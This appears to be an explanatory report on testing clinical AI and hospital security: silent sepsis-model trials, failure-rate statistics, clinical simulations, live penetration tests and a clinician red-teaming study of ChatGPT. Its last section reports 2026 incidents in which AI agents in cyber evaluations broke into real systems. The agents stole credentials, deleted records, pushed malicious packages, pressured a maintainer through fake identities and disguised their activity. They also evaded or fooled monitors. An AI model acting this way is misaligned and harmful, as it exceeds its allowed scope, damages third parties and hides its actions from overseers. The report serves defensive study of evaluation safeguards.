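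Other effects are slower and less visible. Invented admissions could enter the hospital's figures for sepsis and deaths, which managers and regulators use. The billing program could send an insurer a claim for care that nobody received. If the hospital later trains a model on its own records, as version 2 of Epic's model requires, the new model could learn from the invented records. Synthetic patients could also distort the results of the silent trial. If the results include 50 synthetic patients with apparent sepsis and 100 real patients with sepsis, a third of the apparent cases are fictional.

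Large tests can also slow the data feed. A hospital with 600 patients that recalculates each score every 15 minutes runs 40 calculations a minute. Adding 6,000 synthetic patients would raise the rate to 440. If the model shares a server or message queue with the laboratory system, doctors may wait longer for real patients' test results, even though nobody can see the model's scores.

All these risks follow from how hospital programs share data, and there is little evidence of how often they cause harm. Testers can avoid most of the risks by adding synthetic patients to a duplicate feed that goes only to the model. They then can't test how false data gets into the record, but that matters little for questions about the model alone. If a test needs the live record, staff must be able to mark and remove every synthetic patient reliably, and testers should start with one.

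### When a hidden score points to a real patient

A silent sepsis model might give a very high score to a patient when no nurse or doctor has noticed anything wrong. Leaving that score hidden seems wrong. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality.

The argument for hiding a model's score from clinicians during a silent trial is that nobody yet knows whether the score is reliable. At SickKids, clinicians acting on the first silent results would have treated every infant as a candidate for surgery. False alarms from a sepsis model could lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take nurses away from patients who need them. Patients in a silent trial also still receive the hospital's usual care.

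Drug trials face a similar problem because doctors often do not know which treatment a patient is receiving, so their protocols allow for emergencies. In *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*, an investigator may find out a participant's treatment if an emergency or abnormal laboratory result requires it, normally after consulting a medical monitor. A liver transplant trial, *Hypothermic oxygenated perfusion (HOPE) against cancer recurrence after liver transplantation* (2025), has someone available by telephone at any time for such emergencies and records every case.

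In a drug trial, the doctor can see the emergency and needs information kept hidden for the trial, but in a silent trial, the unproven score may be the only sign of an emergency. Hospitals should treat the score differently from the data behind it. A researcher who notices a dangerously high potassium result that nobody has acted on should call the ward at once, because the result is alarming whatever the model predicts. If only the score is high, the case for calling is weaker and depends on how well the model has done so far.

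Hospitals can hide the scores from everyone until the patients have gone home, which suits an unproven model and makes the comparison with outcomes cleaner. Alternatively, a clinician outside the treating team can review the highest scores as they appear and call the ward if the record supports the concern. This may help some patients, but it also changes the results, because a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop sepsis, and the model's correct warning would then look like a false alarm. Wu, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Unblinding at disease progression in double-blinded randomized controlled cancer drug clinical trials*, describe the same conflict in cancer research, where telling patients which drug they received can improve their next treatment but make the survival results harder to interpret. Only 26 of the 134 Chinese trials they examined allowed patients to be told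 when their disease progressed.

For a sepsis model, a sensible compromise is to start with delayed review and have an independent group check the results at fixed intervals. If the model clearly finds patients whom staff miss, the group can end the silent phase early. The trial can affect care once anyone may act on a score. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that patients should at least be told when their data are used in such a trial.

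When a test uses synthetic patients, a reviewer who knows the test is under way may dismiss a warning about a real patient as part of it. The reviewer therefore needs an immediate way to check which patients are synthetic.

### How much a run of clean trials proves

Suppose testers try 300 cases and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set this probability to 5 percent:

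(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is 1 percent. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 patients a year could still have up to 100 failures a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

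The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. In the second SickKids trial, the model identified all six scans of girls' kidneys that needed surgery, and the published confidence interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent. Even if the six scans were independent, that result would be compatible with a model that misses up to 39 percent of similar cases.

Independence matters as much as the number of trials. Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of the same child as separate cases, which makes their results look more certain than they are. The problem is greater with constructed cases. Pias and colleagues made 126,950 of their cases by changing several vital signs in the same five records. If a model had passed all of them, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.002 percent on its failure rate. But if the model treated every version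 of a patient alike, the test would amount to only five independent trials, with an upper bound of 45 percent. The bound also applies only to the version tested, so the count starts again when a model is retrained.

Clean trials say something about ordinary patients only if the testers sampled ordinary patients. A model's overall failure rate is

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each w is the share of patients of a particular type and each f is the model's failure rate for that type. Suppose a model misses 66 percent of patients with extreme vital signs and makes mistakes with 2 percent of everyone else. If 1 patient in 100 has extreme signs, the overall failure rate is 2.6 percent. If 1 in 10 does, as might happen in intensive care, it is 8.4 percent. Chosen attacks can help estimate f for the types that the testers thought of, but they provide no information about w.

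For the same reason, 300 unsuccessful attacks do not show that the model fails on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary patients, because the testers may not have tried the kind of case it gets wrong. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a hospital can run the model silently on consecutive patients. This can take a long time. If 5 percent of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 6,000 stays to observe 300 cases.

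A model's everyday failure rate is little help against an attacker, who can look for the type of case the model fails on most often and use it every time. A hospital therefore needs to test the model with deliberately chosen attacks to find such cases, even though the success rate of those attacks doesn't measure how often the model will fail on an ordinary day.

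## Exercises in simulated clinics and tests inside working organisations

Attacking a copy of a model shows whether it gives a wrong answer, but not what a nurse or doctor would do next. Hospitals can study that in a simulation, where staff treat a mannequin or an actor while equipment fails. *Simulation-based research for digital health pathologies* points out that this lets researchers watch a team respond to an unexpected crisis, which they cannot do in real care. Someone has to test a working organisation to learn whether an attacker could reach the equipment.

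### Doctors working without their computers

*Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations* (Dameff, Selzer and colleagues, 2019) describes three simulations developed to teach clinicians to recognise, treat and prevent harm from vulnerable medical devices. According to the trade publication HealthLeaders, the devices were a bedside infusion pump, an insulin pump and an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. The team interviewed manufacturers and wrote a patient's story around each device, using vulnerabilities that journalists or security researchers had already made public. This kept the scenarios technically plausible, though a simulation cannot show how likely such an attack is.

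A later exercise simulated the loss of a whole hospital network. *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes its first run, in November 2022 at the CyberMed Summit, a healthcare cybersecurity conference in California. One intensive-care doctor looked after four patients, three of them mannequins and one an actor. Partway through, the doctor heard over a loudspeaker that the network was down, and lost access to the electronic records, the imaging archive, the hospital's phones and most laboratory results.

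Each patient needed something the network normally provides. One man was bleeding internally after bowel surgery, and the doctor had to find the bleeding with bedside ultrasound and order blood without the usual matching test. Another man needed dialysis, but nobody could open his earlier treatment records. A third had a complication of diabetes whose treatment lowers potassium, and his heart stopped while the laboratory results were unavailable. A woman with COVID-19 needed a breathing tube, and her nurse had to go and find a doctor because the pagers did not work.

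The doctor managed all four emergencies with little prompting but did not immediately suspect a cyberattack, despite having worked during a real ransomware attack. This may make little difference to patients during an outage, because they need the same treatment whether an attacker or a faulty update stopped the network. It matters more to security staff, who may have an intruder to remove.

The exercise is useful mainly for finding gaps in a hospital's downtime procedures, the manual methods staff use when a computer system is unavailable. For example, staff could still measure blood sugar at the bedside, but the doctor had to infer that the patient's potassium was low from his condition and heart rhythm. The exercise tested only one experienced volunteer, so it does not show how other doctors would cope. The script also set when each patient would get worse, so the cardiac arrest is not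 evidence of how often missing laboratory results would cause one.

### Nurses facing false readings

Recognising a fault matters much more when equipment gives false readings than when it stops, because staff who treat a false reading can injure a patient who was fine. Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, studied this with 20 intensive-care nurses in a German hospital's simulation facility. Each nurse cared for three patients, played by actors, who were supposedly receiving drugs to thin their blood and stabilise their blood pressure. Another nurse, who knew about the experiment, played a colleague. The researchers told participants the study was about improving workflows.

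The monitors began to show dangerously low blood pressure, first for one patient and then for the other two, about a minute and a half apart. In the last phase, all six monitors on the ward showed it at once. The patients looked well and said they felt fine.

None of the nurses rejected the readings until the last phase, when 12 of the 20 did. Two of those 12 had to correct treatment they had already given. Of the other eight, four stopped acting because they were uncertain and frustrated, and four gave treatment that would have harmed a real patient.

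Fewer nurses might notice a subtler attack. Six patients rarely lose blood pressure at the same moment, the colleague gave hints, and the patients were awake to contradict the monitors. An attacker who altered the monitor of one unconscious patient would leave none of these clues. But the last phase lasted only about four minutes on average, so with more time some of the eight might have noticed the attack. The sample is also small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of nurses who would notice this attack runs from about 36 to 81 percent.

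The nurses who rejected the readings spoke more with their patients in the last phase, spent more time at the central monitor and used manual equipment more often. This behaviour may have helped them spot the false readings, or they may have acted this way because they already doubted the monitor. Some decided that there was a technical fault, which was enough to stop them from treating the false readings without having to identify an attack. A hospital could therefore train staff to use a manual blood-pressure cuff whenever the monitor's readings don't match the patient's apparent condition.

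Because the study deceived the nurses and put them under stress, Willing and colleagues had psychological support available, explained its purpose afterwards and let participants withdraw their data.

A simulation can also take place in a working department, with its real rooms, equipment and interruptions. In *IN SITU*, emergency staff treated a mannequin with severe injuries or a cardiac arrest in sessions of about 30 minutes, some of them unannounced. The sessions could affect real patients, so the researchers used a list of criteria for cancelling them. They also took care to keep real and fake drugs apart, because a fake drug left in a medicine cupboard could reach a patient. A hospital that added a staged computer failure would similarly need to make sure that only the team in the exercise saw it on their screens.

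### Clinicians attacking chatbots with invented cases

Clinicians can also act as attackers. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical specialists to look for faults in ChatGPT. The participants worked in mixed groups and wrote requests that a clinician might make, using patient notes the organisers had invented or scenarios of their own. The organisers asked them to leave out crude provocations that nobody would use in real care.

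The researchers gave the same 376 requests to each version of ChatGPT. Six medical students then reviewed the answers for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias. Two of them judged each answer, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Version | When tested | Inappropriate answers (of 376) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November–December 2023 | 97 | 26% |
| GPT-4 | November–December 2023 | 62 | 16% |
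| GPT-4 with internet access | November–December 2023 | 67 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 77 | 20% |

Of the 1,504 answers, 303 were inappropriate, and about half of those contained false statements. Indirect requests were particularly effective. When asked whether it was acceptable to leave health information in a public place, ChatGPT answered no. But when a participant asked for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, GPT-4 wrote it. GPT-3.5, playing a cancer doctor, agreed to suspend a patient's do-not-resuscitate order because the patient's relative threatened to sue.

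The overall figure of 20.1 percent, like those from other deliberately chosen attacks, is not an everyday error rate, and newer models have replaced all four versions. The requests are still useful because a hospital can run them on each new version. GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers to 81 requests that at least one later version got wrong. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, but they are a good reason not to assume that an update only removes faults.

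*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found red teaming in seven of its included studies and treated it as a way to reduce false statements. Red teaming finds false statements, but it reduces them only if developers or users act on the results.

The invented notes protected real patients' privacy. No version of the chatbots warned participants against giving a public chatbot notes that contained identifying details, so organisers of similar exercises need to provide invented cases beforehand and forbid real ones.

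### A covert test in a radiology department

Mirsky and colleagues showed that false tumours could mislead radiologists, then tested whether an attacker could gain access to a scan. A hospital gave them full permission to test its radiology department covertly. One night, they waited for cleaners to open the doors, found the CT scanner's room and connected a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the imaging archive's network. Installing it and hiding it under a floor panel took 30 seconds. They could then control the computer from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

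The team scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner's workstation sent them over the network twice, once to an internal viewing service and once to the archive. The device could read both copies, although the connection to the archive should have been encrypted. Within ten minutes, it had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff. The team reported the weaknesses to the hospital's IT staff and the archive's supplier.

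The dummy was a good safeguard because nobody's treatment depended on its scan. But the passwords belonged to real people, and some could probably have opened patients' records. The account of the test does not say whether the team deleted the passwords or the hospital had staff change them.

It is also unclear whether an altered image could have entered a patient's care. Mirsky and colleagues say they verified that they could intercept and manipulate scans, but the only scan they describe is the dummy's, and they do not say whether they sent an altered copy on to the archive. The device was between the scanner and the archive, so any patient scans taken while it was connected would have passed through it. Mirsky and colleagues do not report how long it was connected or whether the scanner was in clinical use.

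The testers could set the device to target a specific identifier, which would have let them limit changes to the dummy's scan. This is useful, but a wrong identifier could alter a patient's scan. A fault in the device could also have cut the scanner off from the archive.

The account does not cover who at the hospital knew about the test, who could stop it, whether anyone noticed the device or whether the test disrupted anything. It is strong evidence that someone who got into the room could reach that hospital's scans, but no evidence that the method is safe to repeat. A hospital that wanted to try it could take the scanner out of service, scan only a dummy, set the device to record nothing except the dummy's images, and remove it before the next patient arrived.

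### A government test of a healthcare organisation

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a two-week test of a large healthcare organisation, which had requested it. CISA's testers agreed the general arrangements with certain people at the organisation. In January 2023, they spent one week attacking from outside and one week from inside.

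The testers found no easy way in from outside. Security software blocked their malicious files. Twelve staff entered their passwords on a fake login page, but the organisation's cloud accounts also required a second proof of identity. The organisation did well partly because the testers' procedures at the time excluded some attacks that can get around this second check.

In the second week, the testers started with a connection to the internal network but no account. Using four different methods, they took control of the central system that manages the organisation's accounts, mainly by exploiting weak passwords and poor settings. A fifth method led to sensitive information.

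They stopped before doing the most serious damage. One of the accounts they captured could have switched off or deleted critical servers, and they showed this by opening the control screen. But they did change some live settings, including one that controlled digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. They changed that one back immediately. They also altered a printer's settings so that it would send them a password, and CISA does not say whether they changed those back. They may have done so, but if they did not, documents that staff later scanned on that printer may have gone to the wrong place.

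Other steps could have interrupted work. The testers tried easily guessed passwords on all the organisation's user accounts, which can lock people out if a system blocks accounts after several wrong attempts. They also broke into a server through the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware had exploited, and a failed attempt to exploit that flaw can crash a machine. At one point they lost access to a vulnerable machine. CISA does not give the reason, but a defender may have disconnected the machine or it may have stopped working.

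The published scope covers any of the organisation's machines that the testers found by scanning. It does not mention an exclusion list, medical devices, stop conditions or a person who could halt the test. The testers may have had rules on all of these that the advisory omits. The organisation detected some of their actions through its logs and alerts, but the advisory does not report how many, how quickly, or whether the test disrupted any services.

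### AI agents on a university network

The fullest account of supervision comes from a test outside healthcare. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents attacked the computer science networks of a large research university. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions. The networks contained about 8,000 machines, including both ordinary computers and small embedded devices. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, uses one model to direct others that can attack several machines at once.

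An ethics board approved the study, and the professionals agreed to let the researchers record their screens. The university's policy on reporting vulnerabilities protected people who tested in good faith and prohibited highly disruptive actions. The IT department knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. This reduced the risk of a false alarm, but it meant the study could not show whether the defenders would have caught a real intruder.

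The test was limited to a list of network addresses that excluded the university's other systems, its suppliers and its cloud providers. The researchers classed service outages, permanent data damage, account lockouts and attempts to deceive staff as unsafe. They gave the agents written instructions with similar limits, telling them to report attacks that would disrupt the network but not carry them out.

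The professionals could restart a machine if an attack required it, and had to tell their university contact if a service did not come back. They also had to ask permission before doing anything more likely to cause harm than to be useful. Allowing restarts may be reasonable in a computer science department, but it would be dangerous on a network that includes ventilators.

A researcher watched each agent's actions throughout, while someone from the IT department watched the network for problems. These researchers were computer science students with security experience, and the IT department trained them beforehand. They could stop an agent in three independent ways: ending its program, shutting down the computer it ran on, or cutting that computer's network connection.

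Even so, a person watching could easily miss one harmful command, because ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours at a time with as many as eight agents working at once. Stopping an agent is useful against a gradual problem, such as rising network traffic, but it cannot undo a deletion that took a fraction of a second. ARTEMIS checked whether each finding was in scope before submitting it, but by then the agent had already acted. Lin and colleagues do not mention a network filter to block traffic to addresses outside the scope. A hospital should add one, because it would work even when nobody was watching.

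The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid, compared with six of 11 from the other version. Eight of the professionals submitted only valid reports. In one of the false reports, ARTEMIS mistook a failed login for a successful one. An agent that misreads the results of its actions may also fail to notice that it has caused damage, so supervisors should not rely on its account.

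Lin and colleagues observed no unsafe or out-of-scope activity by the professionals or the agents. They do not report how often supervisors intervened, whether anyone restarted a machine or how well the network performed during the test. With only ten professionals and no incidents, the true incident rate could still be as high as 26 percent per person, by the same calculation as for clean trials of a prediction model. For the two main ARTEMIS runs, the upper limit is 78 percent. The agents also used models from 2025 or earlier, and agents in other tests did act outside their scope in 2026.

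### Fault injection and gradual exposure

Companies that run large online services deliberately break parts of their own systems while customers are using them, to check that the rest keeps working. Engineers call this fault injection or chaos engineering. In 2011, Netflix described a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Penetration testers can borrow safeguards from fault injection, even though its purpose is not to find a way into a system.

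Netflix later developed a system that exposes only a small group of users to a fault and compares them with a similar group that isn't exposed. This helps engineers tell the fault's effects from unrelated problems that affect everyone. The system ends the experiment automatically if the exposed group does clearly worse. If nothing goes wrong, engineers can gradually widen the test.

A small group limits the damage that happens between the first sign of trouble and the moment the test stops. If an imaging archive delivers r scans a minute, the test affects a share s of them, a fraction f of the affected scans fail, and stopping takes t minutes, then the expected number of further failures is

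r × s × f × t

Suppose the archive delivers ten scans a minute, the test causes one in ten of the deliveries it affects to fail, and stopping the test takes five minutes. If the test affects every delivery, the hospital should expect five more failures before the test ends. If it affects 2 percent of deliveries, the expected number is 0.1.

However, a small group also takes longer to reveal a problem. In this example, a test on 2 percent of deliveries would produce one failure every 50 minutes on average, so a ten-minute test would end without one about four times in five. Netflix has enough customers to get a clear result quickly from a small share of them, but a hospital may have too few scans. Testers should therefore decide how many scans each stage needs before they widen the test, rather than waiting a few minutes.

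Automatic stopping also works only if a computer can measure the harm, and it may not detect a scan under the wrong patient's name. Stopping a test cannot reverse a treatment decision, whereas a viewer whose film fails to load can try again. Some attacks cannot be confined to a small group, because every ward uses the same central database. Gradual exposure is therefore better suited to testing whether a system can handle extra traffic or the loss of a server than to testing what happens when someone alters clinical data.

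CISA recommends testing security continually and at scale in production. A hospital should do this only after running the test on a replica and then on a small part of the live system.

### Combining simulations and live tests

The simulations used real clinicians, but the organisers decided that the attack would succeed. In the live tests, attackers had to find a real route through the network, but the published accounts include almost nothing about how clinicians responded. In the CT scanner test, for example, the testers found a way to reach the images but did not follow an altered scan to a doctor. The experiment with false monitor readings started at the bedside and did not test whether an attacker could get into that hospital's monitors.

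Multiplying the results would give a poor estimate of the risk to a patient, because the studies involved different equipment, organisations and attacks. A nurse who is good at spotting a false blood-pressure reading may not notice a missing sepsis alert. A hospital could get a better estimate by combining the two methods itself. Testers could attack the live system until they had shown, with a harmless marker, that they could alter a reading. Staff could then face a false version of that reading in a simulation, without the testers changing any patient's data.

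Detection by security staff is harder to simulate because it depends on the organisation's actual logs, alerts and working habits. In these live tests, only CISA reported that defenders noticed some of the attack. A hospital that wants to measure detection therefore needs a covert live test with a control team.

None of the accounts of these live tests describes a disruption, but this is weak evidence that such tests are safe, because organisations have reasons not to report accidents. CISA published its advisory in coordination with the organisation it had tested, 11 months after the test. If 100 hospitals ran tests, five of them lost a service as a result, and only a few of the other 95 published their results, the public record would look much like the present one. Testing companies could correct this bias by publishing figures for all their live tests without naming their clients.

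## Incident reports from AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute published accounts of accidents in their tests. They had set AI agents to attack simulated networks, but some agents attacked real companies and people who had not agreed to be tested.

### What a cyber capability evaluation measures

A cyber capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can attack computer systems. Developers usually run several before releasing a model, to find out how much it could help a criminal and which safeguards it needs. One common type is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The model chooses its own methods and may work for more than a day without human help.

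Publicly released models often come with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking requests and the answers to them. Evaluators switch these filters off to measure what the model can do without them, which developers need to know because an attacker might find a way around them. The model's safety training remains because it is part of the model itself.

Everything outside the simulated network is a live system that belongs to someone else. With the filters off, the sandbox may be the only barrier between the internet and an agent whose task is to attack.

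### Four incidents in tests built by Irregular

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real organisations in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company.

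All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a security company that builds tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had not told them where they could look for the flag. The machines were in fact online. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither noticed until the July review.

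The four runs against one company involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company with the same name as a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The July account does not mention any destruction. Anthropic's fuller assessment on 9 September added that the model had deleted records, and SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* specifies that it deleted a user account.

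A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

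An internal research model's simulated target shut down after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into systems unrelated to the exercise. It stopped once it concluded that those systems were real. The July account does not describe the scanned machines or report whether the scan crashed any of them.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering records for an outside review. Its July search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In one of those runs, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target. According to SC Media, the model tried and failed eight times to leave the exercise. It then took over a third party's machine, viewed one person's private information and changed some system settings.

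OpenAI's models had also undergone Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July of a similar accident, in which a model broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials to operate the site.

Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI are among the other companies that have disclosed cases, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* links the Meta case to the company's Muse Spark model.

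### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attacked two simulated networks over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

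In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The model also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI tools to run malicious code.

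AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. In several cases, the worst outcome depended on whether a person was paying attention.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions had less effect. OpenAI reports that the model registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but there is no evidence that any outside system connected to it.

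The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team looked at the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

### Connections left open by mistake and on purpose

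| | Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | Several developers' models at UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | A simulated network with no internet | A simulated network with no internet | Attacks only on simulated networks; internet for downloading tools |
| Actual internet access | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions on scope | Told they had no internet access; no limits on where to look | Told they had no internet access | Told which networks were in scope and that several systems were not; no rules on using the internet |
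| Who noticed, and when | Anthropic, on 24 July and in August, up to seven months afterwards | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July, within three days |
| Damage | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records, malicious software run on 15 systems | Break-in at one website; no known effect beyond that site's own data | No resulting harm found; malicious code and fake accounts on GitHub |

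In Irregular's tests, everyone responsible thought the agents were isolated, but a simple connection test before the runs would have shown that they were not. The same test would have found nothing wrong at AISI, where the connection worked as intended. AISI's mistake was to give agents access for downloading tools without limiting it to that use.

The difference also affects how much can be inferred from the models' behaviour. Anthropic had told its models something false about their situation, so they had some reason to treat the websites they reached as simulated. AISI's agents had internet access by design, so an attack on a third party is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

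None of the victims whom Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had not searched its records, those companies might never have learned that someone had copied their data. At AISI, the agent's use of Tor led to its discovery. If it had attacked the same people over an ordinary connection, it might have continued for longer.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

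Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, but the published figures do not include how many had an open connection and a task that might lead the agent to use it. Any runs in a properly sealed environment lower the rate without showing what an agent would do if it had a way out.

The runs also were not independent. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four runs of one evaluation, as SC Media describes it. If there were no other runs of that evaluation, its failure rate on that task was 100 percent. As with the prediction-model tests built from five patients' records, repeated runs of one scenario are worth less than their number suggests. If n runs are divided into groups of m runs with the same scenario, the equivalent number of independent runs is roughly

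n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a scenario, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 runs, 100 on each of ten scenarios, and ρ is 0.2. The runs are then worth about 48 independent ones.

AISI's runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used this material. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a token that came from another developer's agent, so its single failure might not have happened if it had been tested alone. Mythos 5's failure rate of nine in 43 (21 percent) may be inflated for the same reason.

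Searches can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million records flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that no similar case remains in those records, but it is not proof. A record with no obvious sign of internet access would not have reached Claude, and Claude might misjudge records of its own behaviour in the same way each time.

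OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it, according to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Disclosure carries legal risk. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate.

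Readers also can't use these numbers to rank the developers, because the tasks differed in difficulty, length and the chance of meeting a real system, and several were broken. Some of the incidents overlap. Irregular has confirmed that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real domain, so one badly chosen name led to disclosures from several companies.

### What each remedy would have changed

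Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI made similar changes. These practices and changes each address a failure in at least one of the incidents.

The most obvious safeguard is to verify isolation before every evaluation. Under Anthropic's practices, a sandbox has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model being tested. Before the real runs, evaluators should also have that model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Checking the sandbox's connections addresses the mistake in Irregular's tests. The escape attempt would not have helped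 there, because the models did not need to break out of anything, but it guards against unknown flaws in the sandbox.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access." An instruction still applies if a network mistake leaves a connection open, whereas a false claim leaves it unclear whether the model may use that connection. The prompt should also list the targets, the permitted actions and the systems that are out of bounds.

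Some evidence suggests that such instructions work, but their effect fades quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run from points near a harmful action and inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction given before the model had settled on a plan might last longer than one that interrupts an attack. But the original run contained more than 1,800 actions, and evaluators should not rely on a sentence at the top of a prompt to control an agent a day later. Repeating the limits throughout the run would be an easy precaution.

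Evaluators can also check before a run that the agent can solve the task without leaving the scope. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts in a way that would lead an agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed. A check before the run would also have missed two of Anthropic's cases, because the research model's target shut down on the second day and Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. Evaluators therefore need to check during the run that the target still works, and end the run if it does not. They should also give the agent a way to stop. Opus 4.6 tried to leave the exercise eight times before its attack, and a working exit might have prevented the incident.

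Live monitoring limits the damage when the other measures fail. AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring not designed to watch the evaluation, and Anthropic through months-old records. Anthropic has since built a monitor that checks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

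Such a monitor is hard to build for a hacking test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that an agent behaving as intended also looks like an attacker, so ordinary security tools flag almost everything. The unsanctioned actions were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, often after hundreds of turns. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. When Anthropic ran one on its records, it missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the incidents reliably, but Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like when it ran that test.

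A rule that checks whether a destination address is on the list avoids much of this difficulty, because it doesn't require judging whether an action is hostile. It also works across Irregular's thousands of runs, where people would struggle to watch every agent the way they did on the university network.

AISI no longer grants internet access by default and now requires evaluators to justify it for each evaluation. The evaluation involved in the incident was the only one without detailed network controls. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had introduced tighter controls and live monitoring and reviewed its test design by 1 October. It then resumed most of its evaluations.

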